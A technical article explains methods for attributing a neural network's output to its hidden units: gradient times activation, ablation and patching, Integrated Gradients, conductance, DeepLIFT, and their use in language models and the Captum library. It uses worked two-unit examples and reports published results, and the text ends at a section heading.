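# Attributing a Model's Output to Its Hidden Units, from Neuron Conductance and Neuron Shapley to Attribution Graphs

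## What it means to credit a hidden unit with part of an output

Attribution means dividing a neural network's output on a given input among the things that produced it. Earlier methods divided the output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. Later methods divide it among the network's internal parts, its hidden units. Conductance (2018) measures how much attribution flows through a unit, Neuron Shapley (2020) averages a unit's effect across many subnetworks, and attribution graphs (2025) connect units by exact linear effects. The word "exact" has at least three meanings here, and a network with two hidden units is enough to distinguish them.

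Input attributions don't show how much each hidden unit contributes to an output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan noted in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) that many papers nevertheless speculated about which hidden units mattered. These papers tended to use a unit's activation, or the activation multiplied by a gradient, as a proxy for importance, but both proxies fail on very small networks.

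### Neurons, activations and gradients

A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation depends on the input. "Hidden unit" is a broader term for any internal part that takes a value on an input: a neuron, a convolutional filter (many neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image), an attention head in a language model, or a feature, which is a sparsely active unit learned by an auxiliary model that researchers hope represents one concept.

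A unit with a large activation may have only a small influence on the output, or a negative one. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative, can either raise or lower the output, depending on weights elsewhere in the network. The sign of the influence comes from the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to the activation $h$, written $\partial F/\partial h$. This is the rate at which $F$ changes when $h$ changes by a tiny amount and the other units in its layer stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all units in a single pass by applying the chain rule from the output backwards.

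### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, and the later methods depend on how a transformer is built. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. These layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

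An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, whose weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much position $i$ draws from position $j$. It also has an OV map (for "output" and "value"), the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$, which determines what information the head moves. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the head's input vector at position $j$. If the attention pattern is held constant, the output is linear in the $x_j$.

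An MLP layer processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map, and its neurons are the units between the two linear maps. Before each layer uses the residual stream, normalization rescales it by a factor that depends on the stream. An unembedding matrix converts the final residual vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

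### Multiplying by the gradient, or taking the unit away

Credit is easy to assign in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the predicted 115,000 and the second for 10,000. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because it measures the effect of a further change, while the product of gradient and amount ranks the first higher because it measures each investment's contribution to the total.

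Gradient times activation, $h \cdot \partial F/\partial h$, multiplies a hidden unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In a nonlinear network, the product is only an estimate of the unit's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, describes the same product for inputs as a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in output when the input is set to zero.

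 So the formula has a comparison point built in, namely zero, whether or not the person who uses it has thought about one.

Every attribution of this kind needs a comparison point, called the baseline. Researchers often use a black image for image networks, and zero vectors in place of the embeddings for text. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they got sensible results from the background frequencies of the four letters and from averages over shuffled copies of the sequence. To get baselines for the hidden units, they run the baseline input through the network and record every activation. A different baseline gives different shares, and no choice is neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local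 Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

Ablation measures a unit's effect on the output by experiment instead of estimating it. The experimenter fixes the unit at zero, at its average over a dataset or at its baseline value, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the output falls. Each unit requires another run. The result depends on the replacement value here too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning in itself.

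### A saturated network with two units

Take two hidden units with activations $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, both with baseline 0, and let the output be

$$F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2).$$

A ReLU can implement this function, since $F = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - h_1 - h_2)$. The hidden units sum to 3, but the output is capped at 2. The output is 0 at the baseline, so the amount to divide between the hidden units is 2.

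| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $F$ | Drop from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Gradient times activation gives (0, 0). The sum is already past the ceiling, so a tiny change in either unit leaves $F$ at 2, and both gradients are zero. This is called saturation, where the output depends on the units but is flat at the point where we take the derivative. Removing one unit at a time does a little better and gives (1, 0). Without $h_1$ the output falls to 1, and without $h_2$ it stays at 2 because $h_1$ reaches the ceiling alone. Neither pair of scores adds up to the output of 2.

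The example closely resembles one from Shrikumar and colleagues, in which two inputs of 1 feed an output that levels off at 1. In that case, even removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, although removing both reduces it to 0. Gradients can also assign too much credit. The same paper considers a ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 11 its output is 1, but gradient times input credits the input with 11 and leaves −10 for the bias.

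### Activation patching

Setting a unit to zero disturbs everything the unit carries, which in a language model may include the language of the sentence, the kind of fact at issue and the particular landmark. Activation patching is a narrower intervention that replaces an activation with the value the same unit took on a different input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the outputs of its MLP layers. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one MLP output with the saved one, and looks at the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Since the two prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" points to a place where the model handles the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would instead locate where the model handles the language. *PatchLens* (2026)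 treats such a shift as evidence that the activation was causally sufficient for the new answer in that context.

Testing whether units are sufficient for a behaviour takes a different experiment from testing whether they are necessary. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one finds the units that restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction finds the units whose loss breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If a third unit requires both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the result, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one restores the result, but corrupting only one changes nothing. The unit $h_2$ in the two-unit network is like the second case, because removing it doesn't change the output while $h_1$ is there.

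Real transformers contain such redundancy. When researchers ablate certain attention heads that copy a name into the answer, "backup" heads that normally contribute little become active and replace part of the lost effect. In one set of measurements that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the original effect. Ablating one head at a time would then reveal only the remaining 30%, which is usually still detectable but badly understates the head's original contribution.

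### Integrated Gradients and completeness

If the gradient is uninformative at the input itself, one can look at it on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and average the gradient along it. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives input number $i$ the share

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

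Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient, and the factor in front is the difference between the input and the baseline.

Their one-input example shows how this deals with saturation. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At input 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives an attribution of zero. Along the path from baseline 0 to input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in output.

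This agreement holds generally. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The attributions sum to the total change in $F$ because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Over a very short step along the line, $F$ changes by the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times its small movement. Adding up the steps gives the total change in $F$ on one side of the equation and the total of the attributions on the other.

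Completeness does not determine how the output is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes all of the output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ all along the path from the baseline. Averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, as Shapley values do, gives each input 1/2. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

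Completeness holds exactly for the integral, but for a real network, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points on the line, so the computed attributions satisfy completeness only approximately. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 percent, though a strongly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output and to add points if the two don't match.

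### Three senses of "exact"

An attribution can be exact in three senses. Its shares can add up to the total. It can be computed without sampling or numerical integration, so that it has no estimation error beyond rounding. Or it can predict how the output will change when someone changes a unit. A method may have any one of these properties without the others.

On the two-unit network, one backward pass computes gradient times activation without approximation and gives shares of (0, 0). These shares do not add up to the output of 2, and they do not predict the effect of removing $h_1$. The gradient does predict the effect of small changes, such as lowering $h_1$ from 2 to 1.9, which leaves $F$ at 2. By contrast, Integrated Gradients gives shares that add up in theory, but on a large network they have to be approximated with a numerical sum.

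Sometimes no method can assign shares that both add up to the total and predict the effect of removing units. Suppose the drop in $F$ must equal the sum of the removed units' shares, whichever of the two units are removed. Removing only $h_1$ lowers $F$ by 1, so its share must be 1. Removing only $h_2$ leaves $F$ unchanged, so its share must be 0. But removing both lowers $F$ by 2, while their shares sum to 1.

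Ancona and colleagues turned this demand into a test called Sensitivity-$n$, which requires that the attributions in every set of $n$ features sum to the drop in output from removing that set. Completeness is the case where the set contains every feature, and removing features one at a time passes for $n = 1$ by construction. They proved that the methods they compared, among them gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and one-at-a-time removal, pass for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same numbers. One number per feature cannot record how features interact. To measure how closely the methods meet the test, they drew a hundred random sets of each size for an input and correlated the summed attributions with the actual drops. For one-at-a-time removal, the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. On a shallow classifier of film reviews,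 which was close to linear, the methods agreed with each other and predicted the drops well at almost every size.

Complete attributions to hidden neurons have the same limitation. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) note in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that complete shares for a layer's neurons match the effect of resetting all of them to their baseline values, but not the effect of resetting only some. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, any method that is complete and linear (meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions) can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens in trained networks, but it does show that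 a correct total doesn't guarantee correct predictions.

These problems don't arise for linear functions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth enough models, an attribution method that meets a few standard conditions, including completeness, equals gradient times input plus a remainder that is zero when the function is linear. This makes it appealing to make a network linear before dividing up its output. Elhage and colleagues describe one way to do this for simplified transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers or normalization. They run the model once, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed on a second run. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens and can be split without any remainder. But changing a token in the original model may also change the attention patterns, so shares that are exact for the fixed version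 can still mispredict the original.

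## Conductance, the flow of attribution through a unit

Conductance divides the output among hidden units by integrating gradients, without changing the network or its nonlinearities. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced it in a preprint in May 2018 and presented a revised version at ICLR in 2019. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which gives each input a share of the output. Inputs can affect the output only through the hidden units, and a unit's conductance is the part of the inputs' shares that passes through it.

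### From input shares to unit shares

Take one hidden layer with units $h_1, h_2, \dots$ The chain rule splits the gradient for input $x_i$ into one term per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrated Gradients integrates the left-hand side along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies the result by $x_i - x_i'$. Doing the same to a single term on the right gives the conductance of unit $h_j$ for input $i$:

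$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_j}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

with both derivatives evaluated at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The total conductance of the unit is the sum over all inputs, $\mathrm{Cond}^{h_j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_j}(x)$. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the version for single inputs to see which pixels or words a unit responds to, and the total to rank units by importance. For a convolutional filter, they add up the conductances of all its neurons.

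Completeness follows in one line. Adding up the conductances of all the units in the layer puts the chain rule back together, which leaves the Integrated Gradients shares of the inputs, and these sum to the change in output:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{h_j}(x) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_i^{h_j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

To compute conductances for the saturated network $F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2)$, we need to define its hidden units in terms of inputs. Let $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so that the activations are again 2 and 1. At $\alpha$ on the line, the hidden units sum to $3\alpha$, which reaches the ceiling of 2 at $\alpha = 2/3$. The gradient of $F$ with respect to each unit is therefore 1 for the first two thirds of the line and 0 for the rest.

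| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated Gradients share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Input $x_2$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Total conductance | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The total conductances are 4/3 and 2/3, and they add up to the output of 2, where gradient times activation gave (0, 0).

### Each layer adds up to the same total

The conductances in each layer sum to the same total, $F(x) - F(x')$, so scores from different layers can't be added together. In a network with one unit per layer, every unit's conductance equals the whole change in output, so adding two of them counts that change twice. Comparing scores between layers also needs care, because a smaller layer divides the same total among fewer units. The published version of the conductance paper suggests that explanations could one day attribute half of a prediction to shape and about 20% to glare. Those percentages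 could be shares of the same total only if the filters for shape and glare were in the same layer.

The proof also assumes that every path from the inputs to the output passes through the layer. The MLP neurons in a transformer layer don't meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them. Their conductances are still well defined, but they add up only to the part of the output's change that goes through that MLP. Completeness requires a set of units that leaves no path around it, such as the full residual stream after a given layer at all token positions.

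### A path through the hidden layer

Calculating conductance directly from its definition takes a lot of computation because it requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to TensorFlow, found that the computation scaled poorly, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Within two months, Shrikumar and colleagues solved this problem by showing that the total conductance has a simpler form.

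Their derivation starts from the fact that input $i$ moves along the straight line at a constant speed, $dx_i/d\alpha = x_i - x_i'$. Putting this into the total conductance and moving the sum inside the integral gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h} \left( \sum_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d x_i}{d\alpha} \right) d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{d h}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

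The bracket is the chain rule for the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line. Total conductance is therefore a path integral over the hidden layer: as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, each small change in the activation counts with the gradient at that moment. The derivatives with respect to single inputs have dropped out. In code, the integral becomes a sum over $n$ steps,

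$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}} \Big( h\big(x^{(k)}\big) - h\big(x^{(k-1)}\big) \Big), \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x').$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass gives the gradients for all the units in the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this form Neuron Integrated Gradients. On the two-unit network, ten steps give 1.2 and 0.6, a total of 1.8, and a hundred give 1.32 and 0.66, a total of 1.98. The missing part comes from the step in which the sum of the units crosses the ceiling. So conductance, like Integrated Gradients, is only approximately complete in practice.

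The path through the hidden layer usually bends because the activations don't grow in proportion to the inputs, and this affects the shares. Suppose a single input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, with $h_1 = 2x$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. The final activations are 2 and 1, as before, and $F$ is still $\min(h_1 + h_2,\ 2)$. But $h_2$ stays at zero for the first half of the line, and the sum reaches the ceiling at $x = 3/4$, when $h_1$ is 3/2 and $h_2$ is 1/2. These values are now the conductances, instead of 4/3 and 2/3. Two networks with the same activations, baseline and upper layers can therefore have different conductances because their lower layers differ.

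Treating the hidden layer as the input and drawing a straight line between its baseline and actual activations would avoid this dependence, but the published version of the conductance paper argues against this approach. It first shows, for bounded discrete domains only, that any method that is complete, is linear in the function above the layer, and assigns zero to units that have no effect must be a path integral or a weighted average of several path integrals. The paper then adds a condition called partition consistency, which requires that if one group of units depends only on one group of inputs, and the other units only on the other inputs, each group of units receives the same total attribution as its inputs.

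The straight line breaks this condition in a network with two inputs, two units $h_1 = x_1^2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output $F = \sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$. For positive inputs, the output is $x_1 x_2$. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. Since $h_1$ depends only on $x_1$, it should also receive 1/2, but the straight line in the hidden layer gives it $\int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{t}\,dt = 1/3$. (The paper prints 2/3, which is the share of $h_2$. The argument still holds, since neither number is 1/2.) Along the path the activations actually take, $h_1 = t^2$ and $h_2 = t$, the share is 1/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this path the most natural choice but don't claim it is the only one that works.

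### How other scores go wrong

Conductance combines the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, the size of the unit's change and the direction of that change. The scores that Dhamdhere and colleagues compare it with omit at least one of these or use the gradient at only one point. For example, a unit's activation alone doesn't include the gradient, so it doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output.

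The saturation example in the conductance paper adds a hidden unit, $y = 2x$, to the one-input example for Integrated Gradients, and the output levels off at 1. At $x = 1$, gradient times activation gives $y$ a score of 0, while conductance gives it 1. Both versions of the paper print the output as $\max(y, 1)$, but the example works only with $\min(y, 1)$.

The preprint's example of too much credit resembles the ReLU with a bias of −10. It uses $g(y) = \max(y - 1, 0)$ with $y = x$ and baseline 0. According to the preprint, at the input $1 - \epsilon$ the output is 0 but gradient times activation is $1 - \epsilon$, since the gradient is 1. This is a mistake, which the published version repeats. The ReLU is off at $1 - \epsilon$, so its gradient is 0 and the score is correctly 0. The example works at $1 + \epsilon$, where the output is only $\epsilon$ but gradient times activation gives the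 unit a score of $1 + \epsilon$. Conductance gives $\epsilon$.

Internal influence, the closest competitor, comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. It is the gradient of the output with respect to a unit, averaged over a distribution of inputs that the researcher chooses, such as all images of one class. Dhamdhere and colleagues test the version that averages along the line from the baseline to the input:

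$$\mathrm{IntInf}^{h}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\, d\alpha .$$

Internal influence omits the factor $dh/d\alpha$ that appears in the path integral for conductance, so it ignores how much the unit's activation changed and in which direction. Suppose a hidden unit computes $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls to −1. Internal influence gives the unit a score of +1, while conductance gives it −1.

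On the two-unit network, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal influence | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Conductance | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Drop when only this unit is removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leino and colleagues reply by distinguishing attribution, the amount of the output that belongs to a unit, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to the unit. They see no reason to require completeness of influence. Indeed, one of their axioms requires the influence of a variable in a linear model to equal its coefficient, whatever the variable's value. On that reading, the influence of $y$ in the sign example is +1, since raising $y$ would raise the output, while its contribution is −1. Their more serious objection to Integrated Gradients also applies to conductance. The points between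 a black image and a photograph are darkened images of a kind the network may never have seen in training, and its behaviour on them can affect the scores.

They also have evidence that influence is useful when averaged over a class. In VGG16, an image classifier, they kept only the most influential of the 4,096 neurons in one layer and measured recall, the share of a class's images that the network recognised. For chainsaws, recall rose from 0.14 in the full network to 0.71 in the reduced one, compared with 0.21 when they chose neurons by activation. As few as 1% of the neurons could match the original network on a class. They picked the number of neurons that gave the best recall, which inflates the results somewhat, but they did this for both ways of choosing neurons.

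### Tests on an image network

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and treated each of 5,484 filters as a unit. For 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the predicted label's pre-softmax score. They repeated the process with the other measures. The correlation between the value a measure gave a filter and the drop from removing that filter was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation.

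So gradient times activation did better on this test. The paper calls this an artefact of removing filters one at a time, because removing one filter is like taking a discrete gradient, and the drop is roughly the activation times the slope. The explanation is sound, but "artefact" understates the result. The drop is a real effect of the removal, and gradient times activation is the better choice for predicting what happens when a single filter is removed. It also takes much less compute. The test can't show whether conductance is better at dividing credit among filters that act together.

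Removing several filters comes closer to answering that question. Removing filters in descending order of conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 removals on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10 removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images. The paper reports no such figure for gradient times activation, conductance's strongest rival, so the experiment shows that conductance finds filters that matter, but not that it finds them better than gradient times activation does. The published version omits the ablation experiments and relies on a different experiment.

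That experiment asks whether units that are important for a class also help to recognise it. The authors chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. They scored the filters on about 30 images per label, picked the few with the highest scores, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone, and tested it on about 20 more images per label. The accuracies over all four sets, in percent, were:

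| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Conductance leads for every number of filters, though not on every label set, and its lead is largest with five filters. For water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence scores 71.95 and conductance 70.73, a difference of about one image. The published version adds a text network that sorts questions by type of answer, such as a number or a date. On that network, five filters chosen by conductance reach 86.58%, compared with 80.58% for internal influence and 73.16% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, all four methods score between 91% and 94%.

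These results favour conductance, but they measure how well filters predict a class, which is slightly different from how much credit they deserve for the original network's output. A filter can predict a class well even if the original network made little use of it for that class, and a filter that the network relies on heavily may be redundant as a predictor once another filter is in the set.

Conductance for a single input shows what a filter responds to. One filter in an early layer had high conductance for glare in photographs of quite different objects, and another for red regions. A filter that scored highly for meerkats also scored highly for a photograph of a titi monkey, apparently because of the eyes.

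### Positive, negative and negating filters

The second network in the preprint classifies reviews as positive or negative, using 256 convolutional filters that cover windows of three to six words. Over 100 sentences, the average correlation with the drop from removing a filter was 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient times activation, 0.19 for activation and −0.43 for internal influence. Internal influence therefore tended to rank the filters backwards. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace this to its missing scaling terms. The word embeddings in this network have mostly negative values, so omitting those terms tends to flip the sign. The omission did less damage in Inception. The result counts only against this version of internal influence, since Leino and colleagues' experiments average over images of a class.

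The sentiment network spread each decision over many filters, whereas in Inception a handful of filters decided each image. Across about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter had either only positive or only negative conductance. Some filters also seemed to handle negation. Three had high conductance for the words "not good" in "this is not good", and a different set did for "not bad". Other sentences that gave the "not bad" filters high conductance contained phrases such as "never boring" and "never fails", while the results for the "not good" filters were more mixed. The paper concludes that the network has dedicated filters for negation. The examples suggest this, but nobody removed the filters to see whether the network then misread negated sentences.

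### DeepLIFT on hidden units

DeepLIFT gives complete scores to hidden units without a numerical integral. It compares each activation with its baseline value and passes shares of the output difference backwards layer by layer. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient of each nonlinearity with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In the two-unit network that ratio is 2/3, so the rule gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3, the same as conductance in the first example. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

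Shrikumar and colleagues, who include two of DeepLIFT's creators, compared the methods on a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations were furthest from baseline, reset them to baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The table gives the mean absolute error (lower is better) and the runtime.

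| Method | Error, layer 1 | Error, layer 2 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |

The plain gradient did just as well here as integrating along the path, in a small fraction of the time, and using ten times as many integration steps made no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because the plain gradient fails when units saturate, and they note that better batching would have reduced the runtime of their own method. Still, conductance might have been expected to beat the gradient in a test on sets of units, but only DeepLIFT with RevealCancel clearly did.

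DeepLIFT is fast, but its scores depend on how the network computes a function. The published conductance paper gives an example with the output $y_1 y_2$, where both units go from 0 to 1 and each receives 1/2. Replacing $y_2$ with two units that each equal $\sqrt{y_2}$, and multiplying all three units, changes neither the function nor $y_1$. DeepLIFT treats the three units alike and now gives $y_1$ only 1/3, while the conductance of $y_1$ is still 1/2.

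### Conductance in language models

Conductance requires a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) tested several baselines for MonoBERT, a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They wanted one for which the model gives "relevant" and "not relevant" about equal probability. On 1,000 examples, the average gap between the two probabilities was 1 for the original text. It fell to 0.67 when they replaced all the embeddings with zero vectors and to 0.21 when they replaced all the tokens with padding tokens. Changing only the query left the gap at 1. They chose padding, summed each neuron's conductance over all token positions, and averaged over many examples to find neurons that matter for relevance in general. A successor, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance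 in Information Retrieval?* (2026), still uses Neuron Integrated Gradients, but mentions newer variants that take most of their samples from the part of the path where the model's decision changes.

Other recent work applies conductance to whole layers, mostly using Captum, a PyTorch library. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) computes the conductance of the hidden state at each token position for the next-token logit, and rescales the scores within each layer to sum to 1. Conductance is well suited to studying how attribution is distributed over positions, because the total is the same at each layer. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the MLP sublayers and compares their conductances for each word of a story with recordings of brain activity. It also identifies the layer with the highest conductance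 for each word. The totals can differ between these sublayers because the residual stream bypasses each MLP.

Some studies of language models cite conductance but compute something else. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes it as an integral along a straight line from a neuron's reference activation to its actual one, whereas the original definition draws the straight line between inputs. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses a similar formula under the name Integrated Gradients, scaling a neuron's activation up from zero and averaging the gradient along the way. If the other neurons stay at their actual values, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus the exact integral equals the output minus the output with that neuron set to zero. This is the ablation effect, which one extra run would measure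 directly. For the two-unit network it is (1, 0), and the scores no longer sum to the change in output.

The difference between the straight line and the real path also matters for finding circuits, the small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. A common method, EAP-IG, moves the input from one prompt to another, such as from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table". It scores each connection by the total change in its activation times the average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replace this score with conductance, which weights the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much freezing each one would change the output, while the EAP-IG score doesn't always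 do so.

For example, suppose one branch contributes $y_1^2$ with $y_1 = t^2$, and another contributes $0.8\,y_2$ with $y_2 = t$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Freezing the first branch lowers the final output by 1, and freezing the second lowers it by 0.8. The average gradient of the first branch is $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = 2/3$, so EAP-IG gives it 2/3 and ranks it below the second, which gets 0.8. Conductance gives 1 and 0.8. Because branches in a sum don't interact, their conductances add up to the total change in output, and each matches the effect of freezing its branch.

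In real models they do interact, and the gain is modest. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on three tasks in two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts per task to see whether each method kept finding the same connections. Circuits from different samples overlapped more with conductance than with EAP-IG, or about equally, and reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. Conductance still did not produce general circuits. When Wu and colleagues used it on differently worded prompts for the same grammatical task, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups with almost no connections in common.

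## Layer and neuron attribution in the Captum library

Captum is an open-source library for PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks. It offers conductance and most alternative methods as ready-made classes. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Captum* as a way to fix the poor support for PyTorch models in earlier attribution toolkits. A user can compute conductance in two lines of code but still has to pick the right class, and some of the class names are misleading.

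### Three questions, three families

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides attribution methods into three families. Primary attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the model's output. Layer attribution estimates how much each unit in a chosen layer contributed to the output. Neuron attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the activation of one chosen hidden neuron.

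Layer attribution shows which neurons mattered for a prediction. Neuron attribution, despite its name, gives scores to inputs. The shape of the result shows which kind of method produced it. In the documentation's running example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters a convolutional layer with 12 filters. For each image, a layer method returns 12 × 32 × 32 = 12,288 numbers, one per unit, and a neuron method returns 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072, one per input value.

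### What the layer methods return

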